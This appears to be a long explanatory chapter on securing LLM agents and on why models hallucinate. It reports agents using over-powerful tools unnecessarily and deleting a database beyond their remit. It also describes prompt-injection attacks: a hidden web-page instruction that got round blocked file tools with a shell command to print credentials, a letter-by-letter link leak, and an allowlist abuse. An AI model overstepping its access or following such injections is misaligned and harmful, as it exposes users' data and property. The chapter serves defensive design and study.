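There are few figures on how often developers grant too much access. Much of the recent work concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through MCP. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that the official server for GitHub, a site where developers store code, has more than 90 tools. Some only read data, while others delete files or logs. Together they take up over 46,000 tokens, almost a quarter of a 200,000-token context window.

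Most applications that connect to MCP servers give users no easy way to allow only the safe tools. Almost all of them also accept new tools automatically, so if a server's developer adds one that deletes code repositories, the agent can call it without the user knowing. An agent's functionality can therefore grow long after its own developer has reviewed it.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use MCP, notes that permissions can also grow, because new features request more of them and nobody revokes them when the features are retired. An attacker who manipulates an agent with several tools gains the combined abilities of them all. One of the paper's examples is a tool for summarising e-mail that can also delete and send messages without confirmation, much like the one in OWASP's scenario.

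These examples show how over-granting happens, but not how often. Measuring its frequency would be difficult even with full access to the software. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a program that searches a server's code for risky patterns, then runs the server in an isolated environment to see what it does. An audit like this can find that a server is able to run commands or open files. Whether that is excessive depends on the application using the server, since one application could need a file-deleting tool that would be excessive in another.

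Researchers have better data on whether models use their extra access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks where a lower-privilege tool was enough but more powerful ones were also available. Most models used unnecessarily powerful tools at a noticeable rate. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10% of the time. If the refund assistant faced such a choice in 10,000 e-mails a month, even a 5% rate would mean 500 unnecessary uses of a powerful tool, without any attacker.

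Agents were more likely to escalate unnecessarily after repeated failures, when many moved quickly to broader tools without trying the remaining limited ones. A developer who tests an agent only when its tools all work could therefore underestimate the problem. For example, if `look_up_order` stopped responding for an hour, an assistant that also had a general database tool might start using that instead.

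Training can reduce this tendency. Tu and Tu trained a small four-billion-parameter model on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others in 2,896 runs. Excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, or from about 132 runs to 23 if these are shares of runs. The share of runs completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. This gain is much larger than the drop in excess-authority errors, so most of it probably came from the model getting better at the tasks themselves. The figures also come from one selected training run, and others may have done less well. Tu and Tu conclude that such training is a useful additional layer but does not replace permission gates and sandboxing.

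## Limiting access and actions by design

The 2026 edition of the OWASP list is based on the premise that someone will eventually fool the model. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP therefore advises developers to design the surrounding system to restrict what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. OpenAI similarly tells companies that authorisation and policy controls must still work when agents are "mistaken or misaligned". The same restrictions also limit the damage from mistakes that involve no attacker, like the accident at PocketOS.

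### Least privilege and the user's own identity

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task requires. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that recommends products from a database. The assistant needs to read one table, so its database account should have no access to other tables and no permission to add, change or delete records. The database enforces these limits, so a deletion request from the model will fail, whatever text prompted it.

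Under this rule, the refund assistant's `look_up_order` tool would have a read-only account. But that account would cover every order, so a customer could still get the delivery address on order 4502, which isn't hers. OWASP therefore also recommends that a tool act as the user it is working for. For example, a tool that reads someone's code repository should have that person log in through OAuth, a standard way to give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The repository's server then applies that person's permissions.

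The refund assistant's access should depend on the customer's identity. The support team uses the assistant and may read every order, so acting as the team would not limit which orders the assistant can read. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar chatbot for a furniture shop. They suggest asking the customer for credentials when the model tries to act on an order, or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session.

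For the refund assistant, the shop's code could look up the customer by her e-mail address before the model runs, then open a database session that returns only her orders. Anyone can forge a sender's address, so the shop should also send replies only to the address stored with the order, where a forger would not see them.

### Complete mediation

In complete mediation, code outside the model checks every request against the rules. A system prompt that tells the model to refund only recent orders doesn't qualify, since the model may ignore it. OWASP recommends putting the check in the system that carries out the request.

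Developers often check some routes to a resource and forget others. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes an attack that exploited such a gap in Google's coding tool Antigravity. The default settings barred the tool from opening files on a project's ignore list, which often includes files of passwords and keys. Researchers at PromptArmor, a security company, hid instructions in a web page telling the agent to collect the project's credentials. Two file-reading tools blocked access to the credentials file, so the model printed its contents with a shell command. PocketOS lost its database through a similar gap between Railway's website and its programming interface.

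For the refund assistant, a payment provider could reject refunds on orders over 30 days old however the request arrived, but it probably doesn't know the shop's policy. The shop can instead run a small service that holds the payment key and applies the policy. The agent could request a refund from this service but couldn't contact the provider directly.

Microsoft says developers currently scatter such checks across system prompts, application code, classifiers and policy engines. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is meant to make them more uniform. It defines how an agent platform should provide hooks and how to enforce policies through them. Hooks are points in the agent's loop where outside code can inspect and stop an action. With this standard, a company could use the same policy with several agent frameworks. According to Business Wire, work on the standard also covers common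 formats for recording what agents do. Microsoft has a separate project with the same initials and a similar purpose, called the Agent Control Specification.

A shop can use a standard hook to enforce a £50 limit on refunds, but someone still has to choose the limit. The hook also can't block actions that bypass it, such as a refund made with a payment key left in a file that the agent can read.

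### Three ways to stop the mailbox theft

Any one of three changes would stop a hostile message from making OWASP's mail assistant forward sensitive mail to an attacker, and each relies on something different:

| Change | What happens to the attempt to forward mail | How the protection could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that can only read mail | The model has no sending function to call | A developer later adds another tool that can send |
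| A login that permits only reading | The mail provider rejects the request | The agent finds a different credential |
| The user must press "send" | The message waits as a draft | The user sends it without reading it |

The read-only login is probably the strongest of these, because it still works if the tool has a bug or its supplier adds a sending function. It also doesn't stop this application from doing its job, since summarising doesn't require sending. The developer could make all three changes, so that one mistake would not make the attack possible again.

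In each case the model may still have followed the injection and searched the inbox, so the data could leave the application through any other outbound channel. Willison reports such a case in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let agents send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images from outside servers, and when the user opened a message, the request for the image could carry data to an attacker, including links for downloading the user's files. The three changes also leave the summary unprotected, so a hostile message could make the assistant leave out of it a warning from the user's bank.

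### Rate limits and logs

OWASP lists rate limits and logging separately from its preventive measures, because they only reduce the damage. They work best together. If the application allows r actions an hour, each costing at most v, and someone stops it after t hours, then

loss ≤ r × v × t

Suppose the refund assistant can pay ten refunds an hour of up to £50 each. If an attack begins at six in the evening and an employee reads the log at nine the next morning, the shop could lose 10 × £50 × 15 = £7,500. If an alert led someone to stop the assistant within an hour, the shop would lose at most £500. If nobody reads the log, the rate limit slows the loss but does not stop it.

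This works against harm that builds up over many actions, but it does little against a single action that causes serious harm, such as the deletion at PocketOS or an e-mail that gives a customer's address to a stranger.

### The lethal trifecta

Some abilities are much more dangerous in combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, as in EchoLeak. He lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft since April 2023.

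The vendors fixed most of them by blocking the way data could leave. But a user who connects tools from different suppliers can recreate the combination without any vendor noticing. Even one connection can be enough. The official MCP server for GitHub could read public reports written by anyone, open private code repositories and publish proposed changes. Willison doesn't think filters solve this, and calls a 95% detection rate "very much a failing grade" in web security.

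He considers outbound communication the easiest of the three to restrict without making the application much less useful. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released in June 2026, limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Injected text can still affect the answer, and OpenAI's security chief says the mode reduces functionality and isn't meant for everyone.

Restrictions on outbound requests can still leave ways to leak data. Anthropic allowed Claude's page-fetching tool to visit only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so an injection could not make it build a new address containing private data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul made a site with a link for each letter and told Claude to find the user's profile by navigating "letter by letter". Each click revealed one more letter to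 his server, and he obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

Every address Claude visited in this attack was already on the attacker's site, and Claude leaked the information through its choice of links. With 26 links at each step, eight clicks can identify one of 26⁸ names, or about 209 billion. An application can therefore leak data whenever a manipulated model can choose between requests that an attacker can tell apart.

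Lists of approved sites have failed too. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, so PromptArmor's attack was able to make it upload the user's files there under the attacker's account. Salesforce let an approved domain expire, and researchers registered it. In both cases the software enforced its list correctly, but the list included a destination that an attacker could use.

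The trifecta describes data theft but not other harms. An injected instruction can make the refund assistant pay for five orders without sending private data anywhere, as long as the model reads the e-mail and has access to the payment tool.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases by widening the third property. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, it recommends that an agent have no more than two of these in one session:

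- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that processes untrusted input (A), has access to sensitive data (B) and can change state or communicate externally (C) requires supervision, such as human approval. Changing state means altering something that lasts, for instance by paying money or deleting a file. Meta's example is an e-mail assistant, which could process mail only from trusted senders (leaving B and C), run in a test environment with no sensitive data (leaving A and C), or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them (leaving A and B).

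The refund assistant has all three properties because it must read strangers' e-mail (A), look up orders (B) and pay refunds (C). Under Meta's rule it therefore needs supervision or a design that splits the work.

An agent can satisfy the rule and still do serious damage. The Replit agent that deleted Lemkin's database had B and C, but no hostile text was involved. Meta says that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in an answer, and that least privilege is still necessary.

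Whether an agent complies with the rule also depends on how the developer classifies its abilities. Suppose the shop has an agent that reads product reviews and posts public replies. It has A and C but no access to private data, so it seems to comply. A hostile review could still make it announce free kettles under the shop's name. The agent breaks the rule only if the shop's public account counts as a sensitive system.

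Stored memory is another gap, because Meta applies the rule to a single session. In a session without access to payments, the agent could save a summary that includes a customer's false claim of advance approval. Months later, it could load that summary in a session with the payment tool. Neither session would appear to have all three properties, so the developer would have to treat the summary as untrusted input to close the gap.

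### Designs that separate data from decisions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose designs in which an agent can read hostile text but the text can't decide what it does. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". They describe six patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
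|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Select a different action from the list, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading outside data, and software holds it to the list | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Cause an error about its own document |
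| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text | Corrupt what the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before the untrusted data arrives | Change data that the program passes along |
| Context-minimisation | Software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query, but not the wording of the answer |

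*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes *plan-then-execute* systems that also check the whole plan against security rules before running any of it, then keep the plan unchanged. But a fixed list of tools gives little protection if the tools are flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a file assistant that commits to two commands, one to find files and one to move them. A hostile file could still make the assistant find confidential documents and move them to a public drive.

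Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model without tools. For example, a user might ask for a form to be sent to an e-mail address in a stranger's letter. The privileged model calls the quarantined model to find the address, and ordinary software stores the result under a name such as `$VAR`. The privileged model then requests an e-mail to `$VAR`, and the software fills in the address when it makes the call, so instructions hidden in the result never enter the privileged model's context.

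### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, extends this design by having the privileged model write a complete program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include Debenedetti, use the example of a user who tells an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. A system of this kind would handle it as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but nothing from the calendar.
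2. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, has a model format the entries and e-mails the result to John's address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It stores the calendar entries in a variable that the privileged model can't read.
4. The interpreter passes the entries to a quarantined model for formatting, and stores the answer in the same way.
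5. Each value carries tags that record where it came from. The formatted schedule keeps the tags of the entries that went into it.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the arguments with a security policy. The policy might allow calendar data to go to colleagues, for example, and block it from going anywhere else.

Suppose a stranger sends the user a calendar invitation containing an instruction to forward all the user's mail. The quarantined model might follow the instruction, but it can only return text. The program has no line that forwards mail, and John's address came from the user's request. Calendar text can't add a tool call or change the order of calls, whatever the quarantined model returns. If the program instead took the recipient's address from the invitation, the tags would mark the address as untrusted, and the policy could block the e-mail or require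 the user's approval.

The guarantee doesn't cover the e-mail's content, so the invitation could still make the quarantined model generate text telling John that a meeting is cancelled. The design also gives no protection if the hostile text is in the user's own request, which the user might have pasted from a website. And the policy has to be right, since the interpreter will allow anything the policy permits.

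A quarantined model can also leak whatever the program gives it. Suppose a program uses the model to draft a reply to a stranger's letter, drawing on a folder of private notes. Instructions in the letter could make the model include the notes in the reply, perhaps encoded in characters that don't show on the screen, and the program would send the reply as planned. To block this, the policy would have to recognise that the reply contains private data and that the recipient shouldn't receive it. It is safer not to give the quarantined model the notes.

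These designs make applications somewhat less useful, and how much less depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect little loss for an e-mail and calendar assistant, because its user's request usually determines the steps. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more. If it can't read the results of its first query, it can't tell whether it needs to run another. A coding agent has this problem at almost every step.

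### What the proofs cover

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives mathematical proofs about such designs, checked by computer. He compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. Let D be the set of pairs of private values that an attacker can tell apart by watching the real agent, and D_ref the same set for the reference agent. The real agent is relatively secure if

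D ⊆ D_ref

so that an injection reveals nothing the attacker couldn't have learned anyway. For example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injection that makes it send the calendar reveals nothing extra, because the attacker could have asked for a meeting. An injection that makes the agent add a password reset code does reveal something extra.

An agent may start a task with dangerous tools and lose them partway through. Dongol shows that no injected call can leak private data if, before the agent first reads untrusted text, software permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. If the agent instead loses its sending tool one step after reading a hostile e-mail, it can send data in between.

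The proof assumes that each injection makes a single tool call and that private data doesn't affect when the model follows the injection. It also requires a plan made in advance, so it doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses every call, like the current refund assistant. The proof covers leaks but not unauthorised payments. Dongol also points out that software that blocks every call would pass his test, so a developer has to measure separately whether the agent still does its job.

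### Human approval

When an agent needs a dangerous ability, the usual advice is to have a person approve each use. The best available data on whether this works comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests. Approving that many could be sensible if most were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users had stopped reading the requests.

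Anthropic also had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them what it measured. In each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests, which suggests that people stop reading the requests.

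The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting auto mode, which replaces most approvals with a classifier. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Willison accepts that it is better than constant approval requests, but notes that it missed 11% and wants more independent evidence about prompt injection.

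Adding a human check to the classifier would have made little difference. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so 110 would have passed both checks, or 10.4% of the total instead of 11.0%. A person who saw only the few commands that a classifier labeled with low confidence might do better, but the study didn't test that.

People may pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of single requests. But they may have rejected many plans because they wanted something different, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

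People should also approve a specific action rather than general use of a tool. Dongol considers an agent that needs Alice's approval to send a message. If her approval only unlocks the sending tool, an injection can make the agent send her private data before her own message. If she approves the exact recipient and text, the software can reject anything else. For the refund assistant, an employee should approve "£38 for order 4471", and the approval should work once, for that order and amount only.

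The approval screen should get its information from the order database, because a fooled model could write a convincing explanation for a bad refund. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an e-mail draft can contain stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen, so even a careful employee can miss it. They add that checking a draft by voice is harder still.

### Redesigning the refund assistant

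The shop can replace the assistant's open-ended loop with a fixed sequence. A model without tools reads the customer's e-mail and fills in a form with one order number, a reason from a short list and the action she wants. The shop's code handles the remaining steps, except that a second model call, also without tools, drafts an answer when the customer has asked about the policy. The limits below are invented, and a real shop would choose its own.

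| Part | New design | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|
| `look_up_order` | Uses a read-only account and returns only the sender's own orders, without the delivery note | Customers who write from a new address need an employee, as do cases that depend on the note |
| `search_policy` | Keeps its read-only key, and runs on a machine that holds no other credentials | None |
| `send_reply` | Can only send, only to the address stored with the order, and without images or links | The assistant can't write to a courier or send a link for tracking a parcel |
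| `issue_refund` | A separate service holds the payment key, takes the price from the order record and refuses orders delivered over 30 days ago. It pays up to £50 automatically, once per customer every 90 days. An employee approves the rest | Larger and repeat refunds take longer, and an employee must handle exceptions for old orders outside the system |
| Memory | Stores the order number, reason and outcome instead of a written summary | The assistant forgets details, such as a customer's earlier complaint about rude staff |

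The kettle e-mail, with its hidden line about five orders, now has much less effect. The form has space for only one order number, so the model can't request five refunds. If the hidden line makes it enter last spring's toaster order, the refund service refuses because the order is too old. If it enters another recent order of hers that cost less than £50, the service pays. But she could have got the same refund without the injection, by falsely claiming that the item had arrived broken.

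A fraudster could open many accounts and collect one refund on each. To limit this, the service could stop automatic payments once they total £1,000 in a day and send all further requests to employees. That cap would also slow refunds for honest customers on a busy day, such as after a faulty batch of kettles.

These limits do not prevent every mistake. If a customer has two recent orders and the model enters the wrong number, the service will refund the wrong one. The answer about the policy can also be false, because none of the limits checks whether a sentence is true.

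The largest loss is flexibility. The old assistant could try to handle an e-mail about two orders, a gift or a parcel that a neighbour had taken in, while the new one passes these to an employee. The shop can estimate the extra work by running the new design on last month's 10,000 e-mails without sending replies or refunds. If 20% don't fit the form, employees will have to answer 2,000 more e-mails a month, or nearly 100 every working day.

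## Misinformation: why models state falsehoods plausibly

The redesigned refund assistant can no longer refund five orders because of one e-mail, but it can still tell a customer that he has 60 days to return an opened coffee machine when the policy allows 30. OWASP calls this misinformation. Its 2025 definition covers false or misleading output, and the 2026 definition, according to Infosecurity Magazine, also covers incomplete or unsupported output.

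A reply can therefore count as misinformation even if every sentence is true, for example if the assistant tells the customer he may return the machine but leaves out that he has to pay the postage. An unsupported statement may also be true. If the assistant writes that the courier dropped the kettle, it may be right, but the order record doesn't support the claim, and the customer might complain to the courier because of it.

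### What the category covers

OWASP listed four forms in its 2025 edition:

- **Factual inaccuracies.** The model states something untrue and people make decisions based on it, as when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed travellers.
- **Unsupported claims.** The model asserts something without any basis, such as a court case that it made up.
- **Misrepresentation of expertise.** The model seems to understand a subject better than it does. Chatbots have given users the impression that experts were still debating treatments that the evidence does not support.
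- **Unsafe code generation.** The model suggests code libraries that are insecure or do not exist.

The forms overlap, since an invented court case is both unsupported and false. In the medical example, the chatbots expressed doubt about matters that were not in doubt, so telling a model to sound less certain would not have helped.

In everyday use, "misinformation" usually means false content that spreads in public, and "disinformation" means false content that someone spreads in order to deceive. OWASP's category covers a false reply that a single customer acts on, even if the reply never spreads and no one intended to deceive. It does not cover a fake news story that a user asks a model to write, because the user gets the text he wanted and the application has not misled him.

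Hallucination, in which a model makes something up and presents it as fact, is only one cause of misinformation. If the shop's policy page is two years out of date and the assistant repeats it accurately, the customer gets a false answer that the model didn't invent. OWASP also lists biased training data and incomplete information as causes, and the 2026 edition adds ambiguous prompts. For example, a customer who asks "How long do I have?" about the warranty will be misled if the assistant gives the returns period.

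Overreliance is the reader's part in the problem. If the customer checks the shop's website before posting the coffee machine, the "60 days" is still false but does no harm. A support worker who forwards every draft without reading it relies on the model too much, even when all the drafts are right.

### Why training on true text still produces errors

The main explanation of hallucination comes from researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. The team published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

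Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They prove that even if every statement in the training text were true, a model that predicts it well would generate some false ones. The proof compares generating statements with the easier task of judging them:

1. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors.
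2. Make a test in which half the statements come from the training text, and so are valid, and half are random picks from E.
3. Use the model as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise.
4. Let err_iiv be the share of the test that it misjudges (the letters stand for "is it valid"), and let err be the share of errors in the text it generates.

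The result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that passes the test in step 3 and the share of the training text that does.

Suppose a model's training data includes none of a group's birthdays, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the judge accepts a date only if its probability is above 1/364. It therefore rejects every date, which is correct for the false dates and wrong for the true ones, so err_iiv is 50%. Each person has two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and δ is zero because nothing passes the test. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

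A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but its output would then look nothing like the training text and δ would be large. Pretraining tends to reduce δ, because further training can make the accepted statements more or less probable whenever that would improve the model's predictions.

Later stages of training optimize for more than prediction and can make a model less calibrated, so the formula sets no minimum error rate for a finished product. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be of little use for most of what people ask a chatbot.

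### Facts that appear once

Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because it appears many times in the training data. An ordinary person's birthday might appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, to estimate how often a pretrained model will have to guess. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

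The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them were the only one of their species she saw. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species she hasn't seen is about 20%. In the same way, the number of facts that appear only once in the data indicates how many never appear, and a model can't work those out from patterns in the data.

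The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The third term matters for small samples. With a million examples, perfect calibration and a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed error rate for birthdays is only about 8%. With 100 million examples it is about 18%.

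A shop's returns period is arbitrary, like a person's birthday, because nothing else about the shop determines whether it is 30 days or 60. The model's training data may include this shop's policy once or not at all, but it includes many other shops' policies. A false answer is therefore plausible, because the model generates a number that a real shop might offer.

Rare facts cannot be the whole explanation, because a low singleton rate doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Web pages, CVs and other articles mention a published paper many times, so papers should have a low singleton rate, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They explain errors in counting letters similarly. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three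 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found the one D.

### How grading rewards guesses

The second part of the explanation is that hallucinations survive the later stages of training because most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

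They propose taking points away for errors. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1, then give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, or c − ct > t − ct, which simplifies to c > t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. This is what happens with a confidence of 60%:

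| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

At t = 0 the rule is the same as ordinary accuracy, and a guess never costs anything. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The 2026 version has 3.)

The same rule can be used to set the threshold from the costs. If a wrong answer costs L times as much as a right one is worth, then t = L/(1 + L). Suppose a correct reply saves the shop £2 of an employee's time, and a wrong one costs £18 in complaints and returned parcels. Then L is 9 and t is 0.9, so the assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right, and otherwise pass the question to an employee.

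Two OpenAI models show how the choice of rule changes a ranking. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, without telling them how errors would count. The last two rows apply the penalties to the published shares:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Points per 100 questions, t = 0 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
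| Points per 100 questions, t = 0.5 | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| Points per 100 questions, t = 0.75 | −209.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini does better on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With any real penalty for wrong answers, it scores far worse. At t = 0.5, both models would have scored higher by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state their scoring rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can decide whether to guess or abstain based on the penalty for a wrong answer. They tested a simple way to reduce hallucination: a model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered the accuracy of all four models they tried, so a company competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. When the prompt stated the rule, the method improved the scores at every penalty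 they tested.

### Objections

The proof shows that grading by accuracy rewards guessing, but it does not show that this is why the models people use still guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that companies choose data, architectures and training methods by their benchmark scores. This is plausible, but they do not measure how much of the guessing it causes. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and so scored lower on accuracy. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same data, reward one for accuracy alone, penalize the other for wrong answers as well, and compare how often they hallucinate.

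A different objection concerns the remedy. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow a stated threshold, using 12 saved versions of four small open models at different stages of training. He gave them the scoring rule on its own, and then with an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." These are the average shares of questions on which they abstained:

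| Prompt | No rule stated | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a very large effect on how often the models abstained, but the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less when errors carried a larger penalty, although the rule calls for them to abstain more. An abstention rate of 93% left little room for an increase, but the threshold also had little effect on four other models that abstained on 38–66% of questions. Even when Moon told the original 12 models the probability that their answer was correct, the threshold hardly changed whether they answered or abstained.

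Training only partly helped. Moon trained one model to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at other thresholds. It answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Asking for short replies raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. A later version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same request also removed its tendency to abstain.

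These results come from models much smaller than those in commercial products. The four large models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but they were still overconfident. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below a model that always abstains. A system prompt that tells an assistant to answer only when it is 90% sure may therefore make it more cautious, but the shop can't assume that nine in ten of the assistant's answers will be right.

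Ordinary code outside the model could compare a confidence estimate with the threshold instead. Moon found that this is only as reliable as the estimate. When he adjusted the estimates on one collection of trivia questions and used them on another, the result at a threshold of 0.75 was worse than always abstaining.

There is also a dispute about how "true" is defined in the mathematics. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training text could produce. By that definition, a model that learned from Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was correct. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors directly, but assumes that all the training text is valid. Real training text contains falsehoods, which models can repeat, so Kalai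 and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than their formulas give. Their categories also treat all errors alike, so a birthday that is wrong by one day counts the same as an invented medical dose.

### Measured rates of error and abstention

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four large models on SimpleQA. This table shows the results without a stated scoring rule, before and after adding the check that compares two answers. The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores by subtraction, so they could be off by a point:

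| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Opus 4.5 gave the fewest correct answers and abstained the most. It answered 30% of all the questions wrongly, compared with 44% for GPT-5. Among the questions each model answered, the error rates were much closer, at about 45% for Opus and 47% for GPT-5.

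Other tests give very different figures. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports average hallucination rates of 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 60% for Claude Opus and 85.1% for the small GPT-5-nano on a deliberately hard benchmark of multi-turn conversations. Web search lowered the rates, but the best combination of model and search still hallucinated about 30% of the time.

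*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that do not exist. Its six main models, all open and fairly old, made something up 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Many real users also ask questions that assume something exists, such as how to use a kettle's descaling mode. The models' overall fabrication rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low rate may partly reflect general caution.

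The lowest figures come from *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), which measured how often five models made up the names of software packages, the ready-made code that programmers install. Depending on the model, 3.63% to 5.02% of the packages named did not exist. The best model in a similar study of 2024 models had a rate of 3.59%, so the best rate has barely changed, although the gap between the best and worst models is much smaller.

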